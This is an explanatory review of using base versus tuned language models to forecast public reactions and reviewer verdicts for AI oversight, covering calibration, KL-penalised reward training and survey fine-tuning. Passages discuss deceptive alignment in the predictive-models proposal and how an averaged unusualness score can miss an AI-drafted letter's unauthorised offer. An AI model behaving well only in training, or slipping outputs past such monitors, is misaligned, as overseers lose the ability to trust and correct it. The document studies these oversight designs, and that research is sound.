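# Using Untuned Base Models for AI Oversight and for Forecasting Human Reactions

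## Base models, tuned models and how their predictions are read

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers build language models such as ChatGPT and Claude in two phases. First, they train a model to predict enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which only continues text. Then they train the base model further to follow instructions, to give answers that people rate highly, or to reason. This produces a tuned model, and the chat version of a tuned model is called a tuned assistant.

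Almost everyone who uses AI uses tuned models, but some researchers think base models are better for predicting people. They might be used to predict how a population would divide over a survey question, or whether a human judge would approve of something an AI system has done. Other researchers prefer tuned models or purpose-trained simulators, which are models fine-tuned for this task on records of human answers or behaviour. Still others doubt that predicted opinion should serve as a check on AI at all.

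The dispute bears on the design of oversight pipelines, the sequences of automated and human checks that an AI system's outputs pass through in training or use. In training, paid raters may compare pairs of answers while a second model learns to score answers as the raters would. In use, a filter may hold back a suspicious output until a person has looked at it. People are slow and expensive, so they see only a small share of the outputs. Researchers have proposed three uses for a base model in these pipelines. It could simulate a population to estimate how the public, or some part of it, would react to an output. It could predict the verdict a reviewer would reach on a case if the reviewer had time to read it. It could also score how unusual an output is, on the theory that text to which the model assigns very low probability deserves further review.

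### From next-token prediction to an assistant

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. If half of all passages of some kind continue one way and half another, the average penalty is lowest when the model predicts an even split, even if one continuation is truer or more polite.

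A base model's output can look odd to anyone used to chatbots. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave a large base model, Llama 3.1 405B, the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answered the same prompt in two tidy sentences.

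A base model's wrong answer is also hard to interpret. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) point out in *Position* that textbooks contain worked mistakes, so a good continuation of "Question … Answer:" may be a wrong answer followed by an explanation of why it is wrong. They conclude that one cannot treat a base model's output as an honest attempt at the correct answer. This complicates tests of logical ability, but it may help someone who wants to predict what people say, errors included.

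Instruction tuning is the first step away from a base model. Developers collect pairs of instructions and good responses, and put each pair in a fixed template that marks where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Training then continues with the same next-token penalty, applied only to the response tokens. Since the text after the assistant's marker is always a good response, the model learns to produce one there. OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), whose recipe later assistants built on, needed about 10,000 such examples by Lambert's account, while Tülu 3 used about a million.

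Training on human preferences works on whole responses. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the InstructGPT method, a separate reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. The assistant then generates answers, and reinforcement learning shifts it towards the kind that the reward model scores highly. A later method, direct preference optimization, trains the assistant without a reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods change the training target from the range of things people write to the answer raters like best, which tends to narrow the model's predictions.

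Reasoning training replaces the raters with an automatic checker wherever a task allows it. The model writes a long solution to a mathematics or programming problem, a program verifies the result, and the model is rewarded for correct solutions. DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU hours to train R1, which made the method famous, compared with 2.8 million to pretrain its base model. Reasoning training's share of compute has grown since. Several developers now train a set of specialist models, nine for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4, and distil them into one final model. Current assistants therefore differ considerably more from their base models than InstructGPT did from its own.

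The line between the two phases has also blurred because many developers now add a stage between them, called midtraining. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) reports that the term has no standard definition. The best documented case is the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3, because its makers released the data and the intermediate versions of the model. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens of midtraining, then a shorter stage on long documents. The midtraining data include instructions and reasoning traces to prepare the model for tuning. Midtraining can be larger for coding models. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) puts it at hundreds of billions of tokens, including records of AI agents at work.

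Such a model is still a base model in the relevant sense, since it has only learned to predict text, but some of that text now comes from assistants. Even without a deliberate midtraining stage, web pages written by chatbots can enter the training data. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) cannot rule this out for the Llama and Mistral base models, and treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as relatively free of such text. A base model's age and training data therefore matter to anyone who values it as a record of how humans write.

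### Two meanings of "base"

Many authors use "base model" to mean the model they started fine-tuning from, even if it was already an assistant. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that a simulator they trained on 2.9 million responses from such experiments makes predictions that match human answers 26% better than those of "its base model (Qwen2.5-14B)". Their training details list the starting model as Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, which is already tuned, so the 26% doesn't measure the gain over a true base model.

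Hugging Face, which hosts most open models, follows the same usage. It lets developers fill in a "base_model" field for anything they derive from another model. The example in its *Model Cards* documentation is zephyr-7b-beta, which Lambert lists among the early successes of direct preference optimization.

Chan and colleagues use "base model" in the strict sense, for a model that has had pretraining, possibly midtraining, and no further training. They count a model as tuned even if its developers skipped instruction tuning and applied reinforcement learning directly. This definition is sensible because it separates models by what their training rewarded. However, a strict base model is not always available. Ettinger and colleagues note that Alibaba never released one for Qwen 3 32B, a popular open model.

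### Getting a prediction of people out of a model

Researchers can use a language model to predict how a group would answer a multiple-choice question. The prompt usually describes who is answering, either a group ("Democrats") or a single invented respondent with an age, sex, place of residence and political views. This is called persona prompting. Using the model's answers in place of answers from a sample of people is called silicon sampling. There are three common ways to obtain the answers.

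Token probabilities are the most direct way to read a model's prediction. The prompt lists the options as A, B and C and ends where the answer should begin. The researcher reads the model's probabilities for each of the three letters as the next token and rescales them to add up to one. This gives the whole distribution from a single run of the model.

The practical difficulties are mostly clerical, but they can spoil a result. Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025), in *Survey Response Generation*, catalogue several:

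- If the options are names instead of letters, several tokens can stand for one option ("Don", "donald" and "Tru" all mean Trump), and the researcher must add them up.
- An assistant may want to open with "My answer is", in which case the first token reveals nothing about its choice. Supplying those words in advance, or blocking every token except the options, gets round this.
- OpenAI's interface returns only the 20 most probable tokens, so an unpopular option may come back with no number at all.
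- Models can favour a letter regardless of what it stands for. Repeating the question with the options reversed exposes the habit.

In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the same question many times and counts the answers. The researcher sets the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities, to 1, which leaves them unchanged. On fixed-option questions, the results should agree with the token probabilities. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that 100 samples per question agreed closely but required far more computation. Sampling also adds noise. With 100 draws, the estimate for an answer whose true probability is 50% will typically be off by about five percentage points.

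Sampling is worth the extra computation when answers are longer than a letter. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing but begin with different tokens. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sample many full answers, have a second model reduce each to a short canonical form, and take the share of each form as the model's probability for that meaning. Human reviewers tend to give reasons with their verdicts, and predicted answers of that kind need similar treatment.

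The third way is to ask the model what percentage of a group would choose each answer, such as 25% for A and 20% for B. The percentages it writes out are called a verbalized distribution. The model is describing the group from outside instead of answering as a member of it, and the two approaches can give different results. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the exact bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The token probabilities for heads and tails were far from the stated bias, but the percentages that the model wrote out were much closer, and so was a string of 30 flips written in one go.

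Base models don't reliably follow instructions, including instructions to write out percentages. *SIMBENCH* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human responses, therefore takes base models' predictions from their token probabilities and asks tuned models to write out percentages (verbalized distributions). Each kind of model is tested with the method that suits it better, but a difference in score between them therefore reflects the method as well as the training.

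Token probabilities cannot show whether a group is divided or the model is uncertain. If a model puts 50% on A, that could mean either that half the group would choose A, or that the group is unanimous and the model cannot tell whether the group's answer is A or B. A written estimate can in principle separate the two by giving a likely split and a separate statement of doubt.

### Measuring how far a prediction misses

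In a hypothetical survey, 50% of respondents choose answer A, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A base model predicts 45%, 30% and 25%, while an assistant predicts 90%, 8% and 2%. Both rank the answers correctly, so both would get full marks on a test scored only on identifying the most popular answer. The table adds a perfect forecast and a uniform guess of one third for each answer.

| Forecast | A / B / C (%) | Total variation distance | Average log loss (nats) | Entropy of the forecast (nats) |
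|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 50 / 30 / 20 | 0 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Base model | 45 / 30 / 25 | 0.05 | 1.04 | 1.07 |
| Assistant | 90 / 8 / 2 | 0.40 | 1.59 | 0.38 |
| Equal thirds | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.17 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute gaps between the predicted and actual shares. It ranges from 0 to 1 and equals the fraction of people who would have to change their answer to make the forecast true. For the base model, the gaps are 0.05, 0 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.05. For the assistant, they are 0.40, 0.22 and 0.18, so the distance is 0.40.

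Hu and colleagues turn this distance into a score on which 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting equal shares for every option. On this one question the base model would get 70 and the assistant −140. The benchmark divides by an average over each dataset, because the score for a single question breaks down when people split evenly. Small distances deserve some caution, because Meister and colleagues calculated that 30 answers drawn from the true human distribution would still miss it by 0.115 on average, by chance alone.

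Negative log-likelihood, or log loss, scores each respondent's answer by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For the half of respondents who chose A, the surprisal is 0.80 nats under the base model and only 0.11 under the assistant, so the assistant does better. The assistant does worse on the rest, with 2.53 nats against the base model's 1.20 for B, and 3.91 against 1.39 for C. Averaged over all respondents, the loss is 1.04 nats for the base model and 1.59 for the assistant.

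This is the pretraining penalty applied to human answers. It needs no group percentages, so it still works when every participant faced a different sequence of choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, use it for that reason on transcripts of psychological experiments. Surprisal can also be computed for any other text. Its average over the tokens of an AI system's output is the unusualness score needed for the third proposed job.

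Even a perfect forecast of the group has a log loss of 1.03 nats on this question, because people disagree and a group forecast cannot predict which person will choose which option. This minimum loss is the question's response entropy. It is zero when everyone gives the same answer and highest when answers split evenly, at 1.10 nats for three options. Dividing the entropy by its maximum gives the normalized entropy, here 0.94, which can be compared between questions with different numbers of options. The base model's loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum, and the assistant's is 0.56 nats above it.

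One can also compare the entropy of the forecast itself with that of people's responses. The assistant's forecast has an entropy of 0.38 nats, which would fit a population in near agreement, but these people were not. This comparison is not enough on its own, because a forecast of 20%, 30% and 50% would have exactly the right entropy but would rank the wrong option first.

Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers given 70% confidence turn out right. The usual measure is expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by the probability of the top answer, finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share that were right, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. *Understanding Model Calibration* (Pavlovic, 2025) gives an example in which a classifier labels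 nine pictures as cat, dog or toad. Three of its predictions fall in the top bin with an average confidence of 0.87, and two of them are right, so the gap is 0.20. The expected calibration error across all the bins is about 0.10.

A program can score well on this measure without using its input. For example, if seven in ten pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat, 70%" has an error of zero. The measured error also depends on the number of bins.

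When models predict opinion, their calibration error depends on what counts as a correct answer. Suppose people's answers to each of a hundred questions split 50/30/20, and the base model predicts the most common answer with 45% confidence while the assistant predicts it with 90%. If the most common answer counts as correct, both models are right every time, and the calibration error is 0.55 for the base model and 0.10 for the assistant. If the correct answer is instead that of one respondent picked at random, both are right half the time, and the errors become 0.05 and 0.40, so the base model is now the better calibrated of the two.

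Baan, Aziz and colleagues showed the effect on real data in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022). They used about 1,500 pairs of sentences, each with 100 human votes on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. When the majority vote was treated as the correct answer, a hypothetical forecaster that reproduced the votes exactly got a calibration error of 0.25, while an ordinary trained classifier got a better score of 0.14. They recommend comparing the predicted and actual votes for each question directly, using measures such as total variation distance.

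Much of the evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from trivia and mathematics questions, which have one correct answer. A model can be right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident and still misjudge how people's opinions divide on a question of taste or morals.

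## The case for using base models directly

Advocates of base models expect them to forecast divided opinion better than tuned models do, because pretraining rewards a model for assigning probability to every answer people give, while preference training rewards it for producing the answer raters like best. If 40% of people call a policy unfair, pretraining penalizes a model that gives this answer too little probability in four cases out of ten. Preference training doesn't penalize the model for this if raters prefer another answer.

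### How reward training narrows a distribution

Suppose 60% of residents would call a letter from their city council fair, 40% would call it unfair, and a base model predicts this split. Its developers then train it with a reward model that scores "fair" one point higher than "unfair", perhaps because raters prefer agreeable answers.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that training on reward alone would eliminate the minority answer. A model earns the highest average reward by saying "fair" every time, since any probability left on "unfair" lowers the average. This would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and the training tried every possible answer.

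Developers usually counter this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the base model. The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Write π₀(x) for the base model's probability of answer x, π(x) for the tuned model's probability and r(x) for the reward. KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the answers that the tuned model gives, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Training then maximises

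average r(x) − β KL(π, π₀)

where the coefficient β sets how heavily the penalty counts. A few lines of algebra locate the maximum:

1. Both terms are averages over the tuned model's answers, so they combine into the average of r(x) − β log(π(x)/π₀(x)).
2. Since r(x) equals β log exp(r(x)/β), this is −β times the average of log(π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)]).
3. The products π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) do not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution, π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z.
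4. The objective is now β log Z − β KL(π, π*). Training cannot change Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the maximum comes when π equals π*.

The ideal tuned model is therefore the base model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled. In the example, the odds of "fair" against "unfair" start at 1.5. When β is 1, the reward multiplies these odds by 2.7, for a split of about 80/20. When β is 0.25, it multiplies them by 55, for a split of about 99/1.

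| β | Odds multiplied by | Fair / unfair if raters favour "fair" by 1 | Fair / unfair if raters favour "unfair" by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1 | 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 80 / 20 | 36 / 64 |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 92 / 8 | 17 / 83 |
| 0.25 | 55 | 99 / 1 | 3 / 97 |

When raters favour the minority answer, the tuned model gets the majority wrong as well as the margin.

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior and the reward as evidence about which answers are acceptable. If r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive, and β is 1, the tuned model reproduces the base model's distribution over text, given that the text is inoffensive. Setting β to 0.25 counts that evidence four times.

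### Covering every answer or settling on one

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, a proposal for using language models safely, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) attribute the narrowing to the direction of the KL divergence that each kind of training minimises. Pretraining minimises KL(H, M), where H is the distribution of human answers and M is the model's. This divergence is an average over what people say. If human approval reflects how likely a person would be to give an answer, preference training minimises KL(M, H), which is an average over what the model says.

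In the council letter example, if people split 60/40 between "fair" and "unfair" and the model predicts 99/1, KL(H, M) is 1.18 nats and KL(M, H) is 0.46. If the model drops "unfair" altogether, KL(H, M) becomes infinite, while KL(M, H) rises only to 0.51. Reward can therefore easily outweigh a penalty based on KL(M, H). With β at 0.25, always answering "fair" raises average reward by 0.4 points and incurs a penalty of only 0.13.

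Minimising KL(H, M) is called mass-covering, and minimising KL(M, H) is called mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) illustrates both by fitting a single bell curve to a distribution with two peaks. The mass-covering fit puts some probability everywhere the target does, while the mode-seeking fit concentrates on one peak.

The direction matters less than this picture suggests, because a model flexible enough to match people exactly would bring both measures to zero at 60/40. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that coverage depends mainly on the strength of the penalty, β, and on the size of reward differences relative to the base probabilities. Reversing the penalty's direction does not guarantee coverage. The paper gives 0.001 as an example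 of a low β. At that value, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by about 22,000.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that a KL penalty prevents collapse because every answer the base model allows keeps some probability. The disagreement is over what counts as collapse. With β at 0.1, "unfair" would keep a probability of about 0.00003, which satisfies the theorem but is useless when the forecast should be 40%.

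Practical training can lose more than the formula implies. *ARMOR* (2026) measured both divergences during reinforcement learning. Strengthening the penalty sharply reduced the divergence it targeted, KL(π, π₀), but the reverse divergence, which grows when the tuned model drops answers the base model would give, fell much more slowly. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers an explanation for tasks where answers are marked right or wrong. The network may not be able to represent the ideal distribution. In that case, when β is small, a narrow distribution that gives valid answers slightly more often scores higher than a broader one closer to the base model.

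### When the narrowing is avoidable

The formula also implies that if raters are indifferent between two answers, the base model's 60/40 split between them stays the same whatever the value of β. A filter likewise preserves the relative probabilities of the texts it lets through. Korbak and colleagues give the example of discarding any text that contains a curse word. A developer can therefore remove some outputs without narrowing the range of opinion in the rest.

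Other remedies change the reward. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which a KL penalty opposes but does not remove. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues instead raise the reward of good but rare answers so that all good answers become equally likely. This helps a chemist who wants many candidate molecules, but not a forecaster who needs the right proportions, because it would turn a 60/40 split into 50/50.

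Narrowing one set of a model's answers also doesn't necessarily erase what it knows about others. Lambert notes that a pretrained model has many modes, and that reinforcement learning can shift one towards high reward while leaving the rest intact.

A more basic limit is that the derivation concerns the probabilities of whole responses, so it applies most directly when a researcher reads a forecast from token probabilities or repeated sampling. A tuned model could put 99% of its probability on writing "60% fair, 40% unfair". That would be a narrow distribution over responses, but also a perfect forecast if people did split that way. If developers reward accurate written forecasts, the narrowing makes accurate forecasts more likely. The advocates' derivation is therefore strongest as an argument against using a tuned assistant as a simulated respondent, and much weaker as an argument against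 asking it for percentages.

### What people endorse and what they do

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) starts from a distinction, common in economics and psychology, between normative theories of how people should act and descriptive theories of how they do act. Raters approve of responses that are cooperative, fair and socially appropriate, but people who bargain for money also bluff and retaliate. The paper argues that a model trained towards approval will therefore give too little probability to things people do but would not recommend.

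If this explanation is right, tuned models should do better than base models where people mostly follow the norm and worse where they depart from it, whereas a model that tuning had simply damaged would do worse everywhere. Shapira and colleagues found that tuned models did better on one-off decisions and base models did better in repeated games, where people react to what the other player did earlier.

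However, they use "normative" to mean both what raters find decent and what game theory recommends. As evidence for their account, they cite the finding that tuned models' predictions in one-off games are closer to the Nash equilibrium, the outcome in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, the equilibrium is for both players to betray each other, which few raters would call cooperative. The finding fits a shift towards textbook answers at least as well as a shift towards answers that raters find kind.

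In oversight, the difference between what people do and what they approve of matters most when an AI system's output might provoke behaviour that people would not defend. For example, a tax office might want to know how many people would lie on a form after reading an AI-written notice, and a model trained on approved answers could underestimate the number. Such training might help a model predict a reviewer's verdict, though, because a verdict is a judgment about what is acceptable.

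### Predictors without goals of their own

Advocates also have a safety argument, which rests on the difference between a predictor and an agent with goals. In *Simulators* (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus argued that concepts designed for goal-seeking agents are a poor fit for GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model. janus compared such a model to the laws of physics, which govern people with opposite aims without sharing any of those aims. In janus's terms, the model is the simulator and the characters in its text are simulacra. A character may scheme to get rich, but the model will write the character's ruin if such stories usually end that way.

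janus called the general claim the prediction orthogonality thesis: a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and with any degree of competence up to its own. This is attractive for simulating a population, because the same model can write as a landlord and as a tenant on rent strike.

The training procedure gives some support to the idea that the predictor itself has no goals of its own. During pretraining, the model's output never affects its later prompts, so training doesn't reward it for steering events. *janus simulators*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares GPT with a person told to predict the text of a manuscript. The person might telephone the librarian at Oxford who holds it, whereas GPT just predicts the text, even if it could explain how to make the call.

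Bereska and Gavves (2023) hypothesize in *Taming Simulators* that a model trained hard enough on text prediction will simulate the processes that caused the text. Oversight requires only the weaker claim that text sampled from the model behaves like text from many kinds of people. The word "simulator" can also understate how hard prediction is. Someone who publishes a list of large numbers, each followed by its prime factors, may have produced each number by multiplying the primes. To predict the factors from the number, a model has to factor it, which is much harder. A very good predictor might therefore be more capable than anyone whose text it predicts.

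Hubinger and colleagues turned this view into a plan. They treat a language model as a predictor of what a set of cameras will record, where the cameras represent the process that collected its training text. The prompt serves as text the cameras have already recorded, and the model predicts what they will record next. The plan is to choose prompts whose most likely continuation is useful work by people, such as AI safety research, and to avoid prompts that lead the model to predict the output of another AI, which might be unsafe.

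Hubinger and colleagues tried the idea on text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they added "ARC Technical Report" before the title, naming a well-known safety research group, it wrote a report that claimed to present a solution. The prompt changed what the model predicted, but this did not show that the report was its best attempt at solving the problem. A prompt can establish only that a text exists, not that its claims are true. When they tried some of these prompts on the base model davinci, always taking the most probable token, it tended to repeat itself or recite memorised passages.

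*Conditioning Predictive Models* argues for trusting a predictor mainly because its goal is simple. The paper's concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model has some other aim and behaves well in training only because that serves the aim. It argues that this is more likely when the intended goal is complicated. Minimising prediction error takes very little to specify, while satisfying human preferences is hard to specify even to a system that knows everything about the world, because someone must still define what counts as a preference. Pretraining also rewards each prediction separately, so it gives a model no direct reason to plan ahead and only a weak reason to learn about its own situation. The paper concludes that prediction poses "the easiest inner alignment problem that we are aware of", where inner alignment means getting a model to pursue the goal its developers intended.

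Proponents acknowledge several weaknesses. The model must also learn which process produced its data, which makes its goal less simple. Predicting people requires mechanisms for long-term planning, which training could redirect toward the model's own aims, especially if reinforcement learning follows. Nobody can directly check the model's predictions about people in hypothetical situations. The plan also relies on the model predicting humans, which is harder to ensure now that AI assistants have written some of the training text.

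The argument supports using models whose goal is prediction, which could include some tuned models. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible that preference training leaves a predictor in place and conditions it on high reward, much as a prompt would. Korbak's formula describes that outcome. But an agent pursuing reward for its own purposes could produce the same outputs. Hubinger and colleagues treat the loss of variety in tuned models as a sign that real training departs from the formula, and so may depart from it in other ways. Later work by GX-Chen and colleagues weakens this inference, because the formula itself produces narrow distributions when β is low.

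Hubinger and colleagues also see a possible advantage in the narrowing. A base model spreads its probability widely enough to produce text no person would write, which is a problem when it is used to predict people.

### One output, checked three ways

Suppose the city council in the earlier example uses an AI system to write to residents. A draft letter announces that parking permits will rise from £40 to £90 a year to pay for a night bus. It also says that anyone who replies by Friday will keep the old price, but nobody at the council has approved that offer. A base model does not reliably follow instructions, so the council's overseer writes each check as an unfinished document that would naturally continue with the needed prediction. All the numbers below are invented.

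To estimate public reaction, the overseer writes the prompt as a page from a survey report. The page contains a respondent's age, neighbourhood and number of cars, the text of the letter, and a question about whether the letter is fair, and it ends at "Answer:". The overseer reads the token probabilities for "fair" and "unfair", repeats this for several hundred invented residents in census proportions, and averages the results. The forecast is 60% "fair" and 40% "unfair", with car owners making up most of the 40%. If letters go to a human whenever at least a quarter of residents would object, this one would be sent. A model tuned as in the example with β at 0.25 would forecast only 1% objecting, so the letter would not be sent to a human.

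The overseer uses the council's review log to predict the reviewer's verdict. The prompt contains ten earlier letters, each followed by "approved" or "returned" and the reviewer's reason, then the new letter and the word "Decision:". The model gives "returned" a probability of 0.65. If the log includes letters that the reviewer returned for unauthorised promises, the Friday offer may have raised this probability. The overseer can also sample several full continuations to see which reasons come up, and can check the forecasts against each verdict the reviewer later gives.

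To look for unusual text, the overseer puts the letter under the heading "Letter from the city council to residents" and computes the surprisal of every token. Ordinary council letters average 2.0 nats per token. This letter has 200 tokens, and all but the 12 in the Friday offer also average 2.0. Those 12 average 5.5, but they raise the average for the whole letter only to 2.2, which would attract no attention, so the overseer needs to score each sentence separately. A high score would not show that the offer was wrong, because an unusual street name can be just as surprising.

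The overseer must also decide how far to trust a reassuring result. Hubinger and colleagues argue that a prediction of ruin after an AI system's release deserves more trust than a prediction that all will be well, because the model predicts only what people will observe, and a disaster can look like success. In the council's case, residents who believe the false Friday offer will probably think better of the letter, so the offer could improve the survey forecast. The council could apply the same caution by sending the letter to the reviewer if any check finds a problem, and still sampling some of the letters that pass all three.

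## The case for tuned and purpose-trained models

Researchers who prefer tuned models can accept that preference training narrows a model's answers. They argue that a tuned assistant understands the question, so it can report a split of opinion that it would not reproduce if it answered as a respondent. They also argue that if the narrowing comes from rewarding the wrong thing, developers can reward the right thing instead. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) makes this second argument about assistants used as simulated research subjects.

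### Reporting opinion instead of sampling it

The overseer at the city council can prompt a base model with an imitation survey page, but this format makes it harder to specify that the estimate should exclude people without cars, or that the survey will take place after the night bus starts running. The overseer can give an assistant these conditions as instructions. The assistant can also work through who gains and loses from a policy before giving a percentage.

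Base models do poorly when researchers ask them for written forecasts. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave four base models the real results of five similar survey questions and asked for the percentages on a sixth. On questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, all four did worse than when the researchers took the forecasts from their token probabilities. The models had to write their answers as structured data, which may partly explain the result.

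Tuned models can also start out better than base models at predicting people, at least in conversations with chatbots. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) gave models a summary of what a user wanted and measured how well they predicted the user's messages. It used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the average surprisal per token, so lower is better. On 8,011 conversations from the PRISM dataset, Llama 3 8B scored 41 as a base model and 36 as an assistant. The smaller Llama 3.2 1B scored 54 as a base model and 21 as an assistant. The assistants may have benefited from earlier training on the chat format, but an assistant in an oversight pipeline would have the same advantage.

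One objection is that preference training could distort written estimates as well as sampled answers. Ye and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They asked GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to rate Reddit users' personalities from their posts, and the ratings varied only about 40% as much as the users' own test scores. They attribute this compression to post-training.

However, a forecaster with weak evidence about each person should keep its estimates close to the average. To minimise squared error, the spread of its estimates divided by the spread of the true scores should equal the correlation between them. Here the correlations were between 0.13 and 0.33, so the assistants' ratings varied slightly too much, if anything. The result also concerns guesses about individuals, so it does not show that an assistant would wrongly estimate how a whole population divides.

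### Training on the distribution itself

Suppose the council has an old survey in which 60% of residents called a letter fair and 40% called it unfair, and a tuned model predicts 99/1. The developers can train the model on the survey result, using KL(H, M), the divergence that pretraining minimises, as the loss. The model computes its probabilities from a score for each answer, and each training step changes each score in proportion to the actual share minus the predicted share. That difference is 0.40 − 0.01 = +0.39 for "unfair" and −0.39 for "fair", so the first score rises and the second falls. The changes shrink as the forecast improves and reach zero at 60/40.

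If the developers keep only the most popular answer, the target becomes 100% "fair", and training keeps pushing the model until it gives "unfair" no probability. The same survey can therefore produce an accurate forecaster or a badly narrowed one, depending on how the developers encode the answers.

Developers do not need the percentages in advance. They can train on a hundred individual answers, 60 of them "fair" and 40 "unfair", and the average update to the model is the same as if they had trained on the percentages. This is still next-token prediction, the objective that advocates of base models value, but on better-chosen text. It supplies records that state who is answering and samples weighted to represent a population, both of which are scarce on the web.

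Suh and colleagues built the SubPOP dataset to train models to predict how groups of Americans answer opinion polls. Its training set has 3,229 questions from Pew surveys, with the answers of 22 groups, such as Republicans, people in the South, or people with incomes below $30,000. Each prompt names a group and asks a question, and the loss compares the model's probability for each answer letter with the share of the group that chose that answer. The researchers tested the trained models on about 500 other Pew questions and on 133 questions from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs.

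Suh and colleagues measured error by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the predicted answers would have to move along the scale to match the real ones. If most people chose "somewhat likely", a forecast of "very likely" counts as a smaller error than "very unlikely". They report that training cut the error on Pew questions by 32–46% compared with the best alternative method, although the averages they give for their four models work out at 32–40%. On the General Social Survey, they report a reduction of 39–42%.

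They also ran the comparison between base and tuned models that matters most here, using the two versions of Llama 2 7B:

| Forecast | Error on Pew questions | Error on General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Base model, no survey training | 0.173 | 0.206 |
| Chat model, no survey training | 0.308 | 0.383 |
| Base model after survey training | 0.106 | 0.121 |
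| Chat model after survey training | 0.109 | 0.148 |
| Resampled human respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Before survey training, the base model was far better than the chat model but barely beat a forecast that gave every answer an equal share. The chat model's error came largely from putting too much probability on a single letter, such as A, while the base model mostly spread probability across the answers. Larger base models do better, and Llama 3 70B scored 0.138 on the Pew questions without any survey training.

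Training on survey data nearly eliminated the gap between the base and chat models on Pew questions, which suggests preference training had not destroyed the chat model's information about public opinion. The base model kept a clearer lead on the General Social Survey, so a developer who expects to use the simulator on unfamiliar kinds of questions has some reason to start from a base model.

Naming a group in the prompt did not steer the untrained base model's forecasts toward that group's answers. Suh and colleagues took the real answers of people at one level of education and compared them with forecasts for people at each of six levels. The forecasts should have fitted best when the prompt named the right level, and got steadily worse as the named level moved further away. The base model's forecasts did not follow this pattern. The trained model's did, although it had been trained on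 only two of the six levels. This matters for the council, whose survey forecast depended on predicting different answers for car owners and other residents. A small base model might forecast a plausible total without showing which group objects.

Accuracy depended on how the training target was encoded. Training Llama 2 7B on only the most popular answer to each question lowered its error on Pew questions only to 0.163, compared with 0.106 for training on the full distribution of answers and 0.107 for training on replicated individual answers.

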